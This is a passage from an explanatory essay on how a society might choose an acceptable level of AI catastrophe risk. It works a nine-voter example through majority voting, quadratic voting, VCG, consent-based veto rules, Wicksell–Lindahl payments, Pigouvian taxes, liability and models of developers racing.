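A society can use the fixed ballots to make the vote more cautious. With two fixed ballots for Halt, there are 11 ballots, and the median is still Slow. With four, there are 13, and the median moves to Halt, because a riskier result would now need the support of at least seven of the nine people. With eight, the result is always the favourite of the most cautious voter. This family of rules therefore ranges from majority rule to a rule close to unanimity, and nobody has a reason to lie under any of them.

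The same method works when people can choose any risk level on a continuous scale. In Jones's model, three people who differ only in how much they consume want to run AI for 11 years, four and a half years and not at all. Each person's expected utility rises up to their favourite length of time and falls after it, so their preferences are single-peaked. A vote would choose the median, four and a half years, while a planner who adds up their utilities would choose six. The results differ because the median depends on the order of people's favourites and not on how much each person stands to gain or lose. If the poorest of the three wanted 30 years of AI instead of 11, the vote would come out the same.

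### When the middle option comes last

The line works only if nobody thinks the compromise is worse than both extremes, and some people have a reason to think that about AI. Halt might mean a treaty under which every country stops, while Slow means that one country slows down and its rivals do not. A voter could then believe that slowing down would lose the country the race without making anyone safer, and so rank Fast first, Halt second and Slow last. Economists call preferences with the worst point in the middle single-dipped.

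Suppose all three members of group A adopt this view, and developers also lower the risk of Fast from 10% to 9%. Each member of group B can now expect 1.001 from Fast and 1.000 from Halt, so Fast moves from their last choice to their second. Group C's ranking stays the same.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Fast | Halt | Slow |
| Group B | Slow | Fast | Halt |
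| Group C | Halt | Slow | Fast |

Fast now beats Halt, Halt beats Slow, and Slow beats Fast, each by six votes to three. Whichever path the nine choose, six of them would prefer a particular alternative. This cycle of majorities is called Condorcet's paradox.

Lining up the options another way, for example by how far each path depends on foreign rivals, would not help. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no line makes these three rankings single-peaked. With single-peaked preferences, nobody puts the middle one of three options last, but here each option is somebody's last choice, so none can go in the middle.

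A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the nine vote on two paths first and then put the winner against the third, then:

- Fast against Halt, followed by Slow, ends in Slow.
- Halt against Slow, followed by Fast, ends in Fast.
- Slow against Fast, followed by Halt, ends in Halt.

The path that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can choose a risk of zero, 2% or 9% by setting the order of the votes. Voters who see this coming can vote strategically, but the result still depends on the order. In the first of these sequences, everyone can work out that a win for Fast in the first vote leads to Slow, while a win for Halt leads to Halt. The first vote is then really between Slow and Halt, so Halt wins instead of Slow.

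The chair has power even without a cycle. If group A still had its original ranking, with Slow second, Slow would beat both other paths. But if the ballot offered only Halt and Fast, Fast would win six to three, because group B would accept a 9% risk rather than go without AI. A developer who could write the question as "our plan or nothing" would therefore win approval for much more risk than most voters want.

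The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that cycles would become more frequent as voters and options multiplied if every combination of preferences were equally likely. But real preferences are not random, and even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. Discussion may also make them rarer. Results from experiments with deliberative polls, where people state their preferences before and after debating an issue, are consistent with the idea that debate brings preferences closer to a single line. Debate would not have this effect if it persuaded more people that half-speed is the worst choice, and they could be right.

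In the nine-person example, the result depends on how many members of group A think Slow is worst. If only one does, Slow still beats Halt by five to four and wins overall. If two do, Halt beats Slow by five to four, which creates the cycle. The ranked-pairs rule would then drop that one-vote majority and choose Slow. If all three do, the three majorities are equal, and any rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally must declare a tie. The voters then need another way to break it, such as letting a chair decide, tossing a coin or keeping the present policy.

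The options can also fail to fit on a single line because AI policy involves more than speed. A society might want to vote on how fast to develop AI and how to share the proceeds at the same time, and Moulin warned that single-peakedness does not carry over directly to two dimensions. Voting on each question separately would put the options for each back on a line, but only if people's views on speed do not depend on how the proceeds are shared. That condition may not hold, since members of group B or C might well accept more risk for a larger share.

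### Strength of feeling

Majority rule counts every vote equally, even though each member of group A gains more from Fast than anyone else loses. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that for a choice between two options, majority rule maximises total welfare only if everyone has the same amount at stake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If stakes differ, weighting votes in proportion to the stakes maximises total welfare. With these weights, Fast beats Slow, because group A's total gain of 0.963 from Fast exceeds the other groups' total loss of 0.479.

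It is not obvious that a society should count votes this way. In this example, catastrophe would be equally bad for all nine people, so their stakes differ only in what AI would do for them, and the weighting favours those who want speed. With other numbers it could favour caution. For instance, a 20-year-old has more years of life to lose than an 80-year-old, and parents may care strongly about what happens to their children.

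If a society wants to count how strongly people feel, it has to ask them, and that gives them a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study this problem for AI systems whose decisions affect many people in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. One strategy-proof method they describe holds a separate vote on each of the system's decisions and counts only which side people take. Another picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. With the nine people, the random draw would give Halt, Slow and Fast a one-in-three chance each, for an overall risk of 4%. Both methods remove the incentive to exaggerate by ignoring how strongly people feel about any single question.

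Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that every strategy-proof method in their setting in effect offers each person a menu of results, which that person's own report cannot change, and gives them their favourite item on it. The choice between Slow and Fast is a choice between gambles, and nobody has yet found a full description of every strategy-proof method for people who compare gambles by expected utility. Allowing payments makes more methods possible, because the items on the menu can then have prices.

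### Quadratic voting

The economist Glen Weyl proposed quadratic voting, in which people buy votes. The total cost in dollars is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9.

A voter who is deciding how many to buy weighs the cost against the chance of changing the result. If *d* is what the voter's preferred option is worth to them in dollars, and *p* is the chance that one extra vote tips the result, then *v* votes bring an expected benefit of *pdv* and cost *v*². The difference is largest at

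*v* = *pd* / 2

If everybody has the same *p*, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and the side with the larger total stake wins. If money were worth the same to all nine people, Fast would beat Slow by about two to one. A member of group A would buy 3.6 times as many votes as a member of group B and pay about 13 times as much. If the price of votes rose more slowly, the voters with the most at stake would dominate. At a flat price per vote, for example, a voter with a slightly larger stake than everyone else could find it worthwhile to buy votes almost without limit.

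The result depends on people having similar beliefs about *p*. Voters who overestimate their chance of tipping the vote buy too many votes, and so do voters who enjoy making a statement. Collusion is a bigger weakness. One person who wants ten votes pays $100, but ten people who buy one vote each pay $10 in total. A company that wanted Fast could spread its purchases over ten employees or fake accounts and get the same number of votes for a tenth of the money.

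Wealth distorts the result as well. If utility is logarithmic, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times richer, so that person would buy ten times as many votes for the same gain in welfare. To prevent this, organisers can ban money and give everyone an equal budget of credits to spend over many questions. With 100 credits, nobody can cast more than ten votes on any one question.

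Credits only show how much a person cares about one question compared with the others on the ballot, not whether group A cares more about AI than group C does. If everyone thought that the risk of extinction mattered more than anything else on the ballot, they would all spend all their credits on it, and the result would be the same as in an ordinary majority vote.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

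The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a different way of charging people, called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Participants report what each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. Each participant then pays the amount that the others lose because of their participation. This is the highest total value the others could have had without them, minus the value the others get from the winning option.

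If each of the three groups takes part as one participant, the calculation uses these totals:

| Expected welfare | Halt | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.000 | 3.087 | 4.050 |
| Group B | 3.000 | 3.234 | 2.970 |
| Group C | 3.000 | 2.969 | 2.754 |
| **Groups B and C** | **6.000** | **6.203** | **5.724** |
| **All three groups** | **9.000** | **9.290** | **9.774** |

Fast has the highest total and wins. Without group A, groups B and C would have chosen Slow, and their combined total would have been 6.203. Under Fast it is 5.724, so group A pays the difference, 0.479. Group A is still better off after paying, because it gains 0.963 from the move from Slow to Fast. Groups B and C pay nothing, because Fast would still win if either one were absent.

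Under VCG, unlike a simple sum of reports, no single participant has a reason to lie. After the payment, group A has its own welfare plus the reported welfare of the other groups, minus an amount it cannot influence. Group A therefore does best when the total welfare is highest, and it can achieve that by telling the truth. In the earlier example, a member of group B tipped the simple sum from Fast to Slow by claiming 1.70 for a successful Slow path. If the nine take part as individuals under VCG, the liar has to pay about 0.57, the net loss to the other eight, for a path worth only 0.09 more to that member.

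The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to VCG because it covers rules that must work for any preference ordering. VCG assumes that a given payment reduces a person's welfare by the same amount whichever option wins, which excludes some orderings.

Another problem is that VCG charges only people who are pivotal, meaning that their presence alone changes the result. When the nine people participate individually and report honestly, none of them is pivotal, so nobody pays. If one member of group A stayed away, Fast would still beat Slow among the other eight, by 8.42 to 8.26. Groups B and C lose exactly as much as before, but the charge of 0.479 disappears. In an electorate of millions, a single person is almost never pivotal, so a national VCG vote would amount to adding up people's reports with hardly any penalty for careless ones.

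It would have little protection against collusion either. If two members of group B both falsely claim 1.70 for Slow, Slow wins by 10.47 to 9.77. If either one were removed, Slow would still win narrowly, so neither is pivotal and both get their favourite path without paying anything.

When group A pays 0.479, groups B and C receive none of it, even though they lose from the decision. Whether society owes them compensation is a question about consent, but under VCG they cannot simply be given the money. If group B received half of the payment, it could increase the payment by exaggerating its loss from Fast, as long as it did not exaggerate so much that Slow won. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that this problem is general. If people may value the options in any way at all, no strategy-proof mechanism can always choose the option with the highest total value and also pay out exactly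 what it collects. The surplus has to be wasted or given to someone outside the group, and an outsider is hard to find when everyone alive has a stake in the decision.

### Paying for survival

Both quadratic voting with real money and VCG measure what people would pay, and nobody can pay more than they have. If the members of group A could raise only 0.3 between them, they could not afford the charge of 0.479, and Slow would win even though the sick would lose twice as much as everyone else would gain. Cautious people face the same problem. At the American figure of $10 million per life that Jones uses, avoiding the extra 8 percentage points of risk under Fast would be worth $800,000 to one person. Very few people could pay that, and those in poor countries could pay only a tiny fraction of it, so their bids would reflect their wealth more than how much they value their lives.

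VCG also assumes that a dollar is worth the same on every path, which is false when the options include extinction. A dollar saved is worth less on a path with a 10% chance that its owner will not live to spend it. People would probably also demand much more money to accept the danger than they would pay to escape it, since their savings limit only what they can pay. The mechanism would then favour Fast if the cautious had to pay for safety, and Halt if the others had to pay them to accept the risk.

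Some people would not accept any chance of extinction for any amount of money. If one member of group C felt this way, they could report an enormous value for Halt, and Halt would win. VCG would then charge them for the loss to the other eight, whose total value would be 8.00 under Halt instead of 8.86 under Fast. The charge would be 0.86, on a scale where a whole life without advanced AI is worth 1. A billionaire with this conviction might be able to pay that and stop AI development for all nine people, but a poor person who held it just as firmly could not.

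## Requiring consent and protecting minorities

Under a VCG vote, a person who refuses any chance of extinction can stop AI development only by paying for everyone else's loss. Requiring consent would let that person stop it without paying. This requirement rests on the idea that nobody may expose others to grave danger without their agreement, however large the benefits and however many people want them.

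### The case for a veto

Medicine already requires consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably save that adult's life, and certainly not to help another patient. A planner who adds up welfare, or a majority that wants Fast, can put group C in danger mainly so that group A can have new treatments. Supporters of consent object that this lets some people risk other people's lives.

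Everyday risks are easier to excuse than the risk of an AI catastrophe. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also travel by car, so they share in the benefit. An AI catastrophe would harm even people who gain almost nothing from AI. Victims of a road accident can also sue or claim on insurance, which nobody could do after human extinction.

Taken literally, the principle would forbid almost everything, since every flight over a city puts the people below in some danger. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm would still violate a person's rights, and he found no principled way to set a threshold. Supporters of consent therefore need to choose a threshold below which a risk needs no one's permission. They can disagree about the exact level and still agree that Fast exceeds it, because a 10% chance of death for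 everyone is far above the risks that drivers or airlines impose on bystanders.

A harder problem is that a right to refuse gives every individual a veto. Three of the nine people object to Slow, and any one of them could block it. In a population of millions, somebody will object to any policy. The veto can also prevent a society from becoming safer. Suppose the nine are already on Fast, and six of them want to move to Slow to cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Each member of group A would lose 0.321 in expected welfare from the move, so any one of them could refuse and keep all nine at the 10% risk.

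### Which path applies when consent fails

A unanimity rule needs a default path, which applies if no other path gets everyone's agreement. The table shows how many of the nine accept each path when they compare it with a given default.

| Default | Accept Halt | Accept Slow | Accept Fast | Path with unanimous consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 9 | 6 | 3 | Halt |
| Slow | 3 | 9 | 3 | Slow |
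| Fast | 6 | 6 | 9 | Fast |

Whichever path is the default, it stays in place, because at least one of the nine prefers it to any given alternative. Requiring unanimity therefore doesn't favour safety by itself. The nine end up with a risk of zero, 2% or 10%, depending on which path is the default.

Supporters of consent can reply that Halt has a special claim to be the default. Group A would endanger group C by imposing Fast, whereas group C, by refusing Fast, only declines to be endangered. If only acts that endanger other people require consent, then a society on Fast can move to Slow without anyone's consent. Group A can answer that stopping also harms people, because some sick people will die waiting for treatments that Fast would have brought. But most people think a patient who needs a kidney may not take one from a stranger, however great the need.

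This seems a good argument for making Halt the default while nobody has built the dangerous technology. The argument is weaker once people depend on the technology, because taking a medicine away from patients looks more like harming them than never inventing it does. It also assumes that Halt removes the danger, but if one country stops and its rivals continue, its citizens still bear whatever risk the rivals create.

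In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study AI systems that an organisation may release only if every stakeholder accepts them. They note that people often judge a proposal against the system already in use, a policy approved earlier or a conservative baseline. For AI development as a whole, these defaults could be very different paths. A society has to choose a default before it asks for consent, and it can't choose it unanimously, because groups A and C would disagree about the default for the same reasons that they disagree about the path.

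A lottery can sometimes win everyone's consent when no single option can. In one example by Choo and colleagues, each of three options falls below somebody's minimum standard, but all three people accept a lottery that gives the options chances of 25%, 60% and 15%. If no acceptable lottery exists, their method proves it, and they advise changing the options, for instance by adding safety measures. The nine people have no acceptable lottery if Halt is the default, because Group C does worse under both Slow and Fast, and therefore under any lottery that might lead to either. Choo and colleagues also prove that the number of questions needed grows, in the worst case, at least in proportion to the number of people, so polling a sample can't establish that everyone agrees.

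### Three reasons to withhold consent

If unanimity demands too much, a society has to decide how much objection is enough to block an option. Dong and colleagues, whose consent threshold let only Halt pass at 90%, have worked out a fuller theory of when a society consents to something. Their model covers any list of options, from medical treatments to a chatbot's answers. It contains no probability of catastrophe, so a society can't use it to decide how much AI risk to accept. It turns people's reports into a list of permitted options, and somebody must then choose among them.

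A voter approves every option whose utility reaches that voter's own minimum. Dong and colleagues then give three reasons for blocking an option:

- Too few people approve it.
- It would come at the disproportionate expense of a minority.
- A clearly better option is available.

The consent threshold deals with the first reason. Dong and colleagues prove that a rule works this way if and only if it has four properties:

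- The verdict on an option depends only on who approves that option, whatever they think of the others.
- Two options get the same verdict if every voter values them equally.
- The result stays the same if voters swap names.
- An option never loses consent by gaining approval.

The first and third properties together mean that only the number of approvals can matter. The fourth means that if some number is enough, any larger number is too, so there must be a lowest number that suffices. The second makes this number the same for every option.

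The first property is questionable for AI risk. Suppose a society permits a path with a 10% risk, and someone then invents a path with the same benefits and a 2% risk. If people's approvals of the old path stay the same, the society must keep permitting it. A threshold also takes no account of who objects. When 65% of voters approve a path, the other 35% may dislike it mildly and for unrelated reasons, or they may all consider it the worst option.

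### A veto in proportion to size

In 1981, Hervé Moulin proposed a way to protect a minority that agrees on what it wants to avoid. Under his proportional veto, a group's power to block options grows with its size. A group blocks an option if its members all prefer the same set of other options, and that set is large enough:

share of options in the set > 1 − group's share of the voters

The options that no group blocks make up the veto core. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) credits Moulin with proving that the core always contains at least one option. He also showed that guaranteeing groups any more blocking power would sometimes block every option.

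With nine voters and three options, a group of three or fewer can't block anything. Four to six voters can block an option they all rank last, and seven or more can block any option if they all prefer the same alternative to it.

Under Moulin's rule, a group can block an option only if its members agree on which options are better. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows what happens without this requirement. Suppose one voter ranks Fast first, Slow second and Halt last, and another has the opposite ranking. The first can block Halt and the second can block Fast. Without the requirement, they could also block Slow together, because the first prefers Fast to it and the second prefers Halt. That would leave no options, whereas Moulin's rule leaves Slow.

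Protecting minorities can reduce total welfare. Theorists measure the loss by placing voters and options in an imaginary space, where an option is worse for a voter the further away it is. The voting rule uses only people's rankings, so it can pick an option whose total distance from voters is larger than necessary. Unless a rule uses chance, it can't guarantee a total below three times the lowest possible one. According to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026), the worst case for Moulin's veto core is 2*m* − 1 times the lowest total, where *m* is the number of options. That is 5 times with three options and 19 times with ten. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) consider this a large loss, and in *k-Approval Veto* they offer a family of rules that protect minorities less but have a better guarantee. These are worst cases, however. In the example with nine people, choosing Slow instead of Fast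 lowers total expected welfare by about 5%.

Rossi notes that researchers have applied the veto core to choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel. In such decisions, as with AI, a majority may accept a project whose burden falls mainly on others.

### Adding approval to the veto

Moulin's rule uses only rankings, so it can select an option that nobody approves. Dong and colleagues describe a case in which almost everyone approves almost every option, but each voter objects to a different one. The vetoes remove all the popular options and leave only one that nobody approves.

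Their Disapproval Veto Core combines Moulin's condition with a condition on approval. A group blocks an option if:

1. its members all prefer the same, large enough set of other options, as under Moulin's rule; and
2. every member of the group disapproves of the option.

Voters therefore cannot help block an option they accept. Dong and colleagues prove that any rule with a few basic minority-protection properties must block every option that this rule blocks. They also describe the rule as a game in which all voters get equal budgets for removing options. With nine voters and three options, the combined budgets of three voters fall just short of removing an option, but those of four are enough.

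An option can still survive this rule with very little approval if its opponents disagree about what would be better. Doubling everyone's budget would guarantee that at least half the voters approve each surviving option, but it would also double the power of every small group. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core provides the same guarantee while giving small groups less power. It compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve the option, rather than with the whole electorate. The table, derived from Dong and colleagues' formulas, shows roughly what share of the options a united minority can block, whatever everyone else reports.

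| Minority's share of voters | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Another defect of doubled budgets is that a new voter who disapproves of an option can cause it to pass, because the people who were blocking it become a smaller share of the electorate. This can't happen under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, since a new opponent doesn't change the number of people who approve.

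### What the nine people could block

Suppose again that people approve a path if it is at least as good for them as Halt. Groups B and C then disapprove of Fast, and both prefer Halt and Slow to it. Six of the nine people can block an option if they all prefer more than 1 − 6/9, or one third, of the options to it. Groups B and C have six members in total and prefer two thirds of the options to Fast, so together they can block it. Any four of those six people could also block it.

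Only group C disapproves of Slow, and its members prefer just one option, Halt, to it. They can't block Slow because they would need to prefer more than 1 − 3/9, or two thirds, of the options to it. Everyone approves of Halt, so no group can block it. The Disapproval Veto Core therefore contains Halt and Slow, and the society may accept a risk of zero or 2%.

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core narrowly gives the same result. If one member of group B adopted group C's view, four people would oppose Slow and five would approve it. The opponents would then number 4/5 of the supporters, more than the two thirds they need to block Slow, even though a majority would still accept it. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, they could not block it.

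The third reason for blocking an option changes the result much more. Dong and colleagues apply it by comparing options in pairs, with priority given to approval. If everyone approves some options, all the others drop out. Everyone approves Halt here by definition, because it is the standard of comparison, so only Halt remains, as under unanimity, and the 2% path loses to the default again.

The result therefore depends on what people mean by "acceptable". If the three members of group A consider a future without new treatments unacceptable, they can block Halt under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, because Halt has only six supporters. Fast is still blocked, so only Slow is left. The permitted risk rises from zero to 2%, even though nobody's expected welfare has changed.

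This gives group A a reason to call Halt unacceptable even if its members could accept it. Dong and colleagues assume that voters report truthfully and leave open how their rules would perform if voters lied.

Whoever writes the list of options can influence the result too. Suppose developers split Fast into four nearly identical versions, making six options in total. Groups B and C agree that Halt and Slow are better than every version of Fast, but those two options must make up more than a third of the list for the groups to block every version. They make up exactly a third, so at least one version survives under the Disapproval Veto Core. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core would still exclude all four, because most people disapprove of them. A continuous scale has a similar weakness. If a third of voters want as little risk as possible and the ballot covers every risk from zero to 10%, they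 can block everything above 6.7% under the Disapproval Veto Core. If the ballot runs up to 30%, they can block only risks above 20%.

### Testing the rules on real and simulated votes

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on 1,048 elections from five sources:

- 319 in which people ranked four AI-generated answers to ethical questions and could mark answers as unacceptable
- 600 simulated by computer
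- nine from surveys about real political elections
- 60 about who should receive a kidney, based on the stated priorities of 301 people
- 60 about how self-driving cars should act in moral dilemmas, with 137 countries as the voters

The Disapproval Veto Core often permitted options with little support. In all nine political elections and all 60 kidney elections, it permitted at least one option that fewer than half of the voters approved. The least popular option it permitted typically had the approval of 4% of voters in the political elections and 8% in the kidney elections. A simple majority threshold failed in another way, because in 37 of the kidney elections and 50 of the elections about AI answers it permitted an option that a minority could have blocked under the Disapproval Veto Core.

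The Approval-Weighted Veto Core made neither mistake, as the theorems guarantee. However, it regularly permitted options that some voters rejected, even when other options had everyone's approval. Only the version that adds the pairwise comparison satisfies all three principles.

The experiments therefore show that simpler rules fail often enough to matter, but they are much weaker evidence about AI catastrophe. In the kidney and self-driving elections, a computer generated the options at random and calculated people's votes from their known priorities. Nobody in any of the five datasets had to decide whether to accept a danger to their own life, and people may judge what is acceptable very differently when they do.

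### Buying consent

A society can also pay people for their consent. In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliament should vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to fund it, and pass it only with nearly unanimous support. If a project's benefits exceed its cost, he argued, there is some way to divide the cost that leaves everyone better off, so everyone could agree to it. If no division wins agreement, the project is probably not worth its cost.

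Fast passes this test for the nine people. Compared with Halt, group A gains 1.05 in expected welfare, while the others lose 0.276 in total.

The price depends on the starting point.

| Starting point | Least that group A must pay for Fast | Group A's gain after paying |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0.276 | 0.774 |
| Slow | 0.479 | 0.484 |
| Fast | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, groups B and C would have to pay group A to accept Slow. Slow is worth 0.479 more to B and C than Fast, but group A would demand at least 0.963, so they can't reach a deal. If payments are possible, the nine end up on Fast under any default, and the default determines who pays. If payments aren't possible, for example because group A's gain is better health, the default determines the level of risk.

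Groups B and C disagree about the best starting point. Members of group B would rather start from Slow. It is the path they like most, so each would get compensation of 0.088 for leaving it, but only 0.010 for leaving Halt. Members of group C would rather start from Halt.

Group A must pay before anyone knows how Fast turns out. A promise to pay only after success would have to be larger, about 0.307 instead of 0.276, and the others would have to trust it. Group A may refuse to pay once Fast has succeeded, and after a catastrophe no court would be left to hear a claim. However, group A's gains arrive only after success, so it may have to borrow the money. Because repayment depends on survival, a lender would ask for about 11% more.

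If Halt is the default, requiring everyone to agree also gives the last person to sign great bargaining power. Once the other eight have agreed and five of them have received just enough to cover their losses, a holdout in group C who stands to lose 0.082 could demand up to 0.856 and leave group A with nothing. Wicksell's near-unanimity rule prevents a single person from doing this.

Another Swedish economist, Erik Lindahl, developed the idea in 1919. He proposed that each person pay a share of the cost of a public good matched to what the good is worth to them, so that everyone would want the same amount of it. The same method can put a personal price on AI risk. For a move from Slow to Fast, each member of group A could pay 0.16, while each member of group B received 0.088 and each member of group C received 0.072. The payments balance, and nobody loses from the move. But the payments depend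 on what people report, so people again have an incentive to exaggerate.

Even honest agreement can be troubling, because a very poor person may accept a 10% chance of death for a sum that a rich person would hardly notice. A company that wanted the world's consent could therefore buy much of it cheaply, although the poor have as much to lose as anyone else.

### ARIA's research on acceptable risk

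In October 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding agency, asked researchers to work on how groups could set risk thresholds together. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was part of a £59 million programme to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Engineers may be able to prove that a system keeps the chance of some harm below a certain threshold, but somebody has to choose the threshold.

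ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months of work. It wanted to know how representative groups could deliberate and decide on acceptable risk thresholds, and which voting or bargaining methods could handle "irreconcilable differences" in people's goals and tolerance of risk. It also asked how to find the frequency at which a society would accept accidents that kill a given number of people. Most of the questions concerned particular uses of AI, in fields such as energy, transport and healthcare, and setting a threshold for one such use is a more modest goal than choosing a risk level for AI development as a whole.

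ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the six teams that won funding. The team whose work is closest to social choice theory, led by Markus Brill of the University of Warwick, studies how to combine people's preferences about AI safety. Another, led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on public deliberation about how AI systems should behave. The other four work on law-following AI, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and verifying safety while preserving privacy.

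Dong and colleagues developed their theory of collective consent as part of Brill's project. ARIA also supported the work of Choo and colleagues, including Paul Goldberg of Brill's team. Both papers offer methods for turning what people report into a decision. Neither proposes a threshold for AI risk or includes a survey of what risk the public would accept.

ARIA has cancelled another part of the programme, according to a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* page. The agency had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the AI itself. The original call suggested that this organisation could write the teams' decision-making procedures into its bylaws, so the cancellation removed the most obvious place to test them.

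## Leaving the choice to developers under taxes and liability

A society could also let AI companies choose how much risk to take and charge them for the danger they create. The case for this is strong because companies know more than any regulator about how their systems behave, which precautions are cheap and what a delay would cost. Having to pay for the harm they might do to others would give them a reason to use that knowledge well, and nobody would need to hold a vote or collect consent.

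### A tax equal to the expected harm

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that the state can correct an externality by taxing it. A factory owner who is taxed for the damage the factory's smoke does to the town will treat that damage like any other cost. The harm from AI is uncertain, so a Pigouvian tax on AI would equal the marginal expected harm, which is the increase in the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage the accident would do.

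Suppose a company has built an AI system that could cause an accident costing the public $40 billion. Testing makes the accident less likely, but every six months of testing costs the company $150 million in profit. The figures are invented.

| Testing before release | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Lost profit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | $1,200 million | $0 | $1,200 million |
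| 6 months | 1.5% | $600 million | $150 million | $750 million |
| 12 months | 1% | $400 million | $300 million | $700 million |
| 18 months | 0.8% | $320 million | $450 million | $770 million |

Without a tax, the company releases the system at once. If it has to pay a tax equal to the expected harm, it tests for a year, because that minimizes the sum of the tax and the profit lost by waiting. The second half-year of testing saves $200 million in tax, which is more than the profit it loses, but a third half-year would save only $80 million, which is less.

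The regulator can set this tax without knowing how much profit the company loses by waiting, which the company might exaggerate. But the regulator does need to know how testing changes the probability of an accident. Under liability, the regulator doesn't need to know that either, because a company that must pay $40 billion after any accident has to estimate the probability itself.

For the nine people, moving from Slow to Fast lowers the combined expected welfare of groups B and C by 0.479. Suppose money can make up for losses of welfare, and a developer sells AI to group A at prices that capture all of that group's gain of 0.963. After paying a tax of 0.479, the developer still gains 0.484, so it chooses Fast, and the state can give the tax revenue to groups B and C. A tax equal to the loss therefore leads to the same 10% risk that a planner who adds up welfare would choose, so anyone who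 rejects the planner's choice has the same reason to reject the tax.

A tax equal to the full harm can also be too high. If the developer could capture only a third of group A's gain, or 0.321, a tax of 0.479 would make it stay with Slow, although Fast has the higher total. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when a single AI company's incentives match society's. Their condition amounts to the company bearing the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit, which for this developer is a third.

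### Why developers race

Without taxes or liability for risk, competition can push companies to take more risk than any of them wants. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level.

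Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. Suppose two teams know each other's skill. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* minus the leader's advantage in skill. It prefers to do this if

*s* − lead > (1 − *e*) × *s*

which means that *s* is greater than lead / *e*. The leader can therefore afford no more safety than lead / *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.4, the chance is 50%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

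Extra teams can make the race more dangerous, since the best two are then likely to be closer in skill. More surprisingly, according to *Racing to the precipice*, information about the teams' abilities can also make it more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources such as computing power between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays the firm, making it less likely to build AGI first. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share of them on speed, and the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

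They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet firms still race. Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, and every firm loses 200 if doom occurs, whoever causes it. If the risk of doom is 25%, winning has an expected value of 75 − 50 = 25. If more competition raises the risk to 40%, the value falls to 60 − 80 = −20. But a firm that lets a rival win can expect −80, so it would still rather win. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some heads of AI companies ask for regulation while they invest billions in going faster.

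Policies can have opposite effects above and below the critical size. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain. The model also gives some support to public projects that put safety first and to binding promises by firms to slow down, since rivals respond by slowing down too.

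In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a loss shared by every developer does not slow the race, so a price on danger has to fall on the company that causes it. Take a prize of $50 billion and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of two companies $500 billion. The company that deploys first spends $10 billion and gets 80% of the prize if all goes well, while the other gets 20%. Both can expect to lose money:

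- First: 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 500 − 10 = −$24 billion
- Second: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500 = −$41 billion

Each company would still rather be first if the $500 billion were doubled. A fine of more than $170 billion that only the company responsible has to pay would remove the advantage of being first, because that advantage is $17 billion and the chance of having to pay is 10%.

### When would companies hold back?

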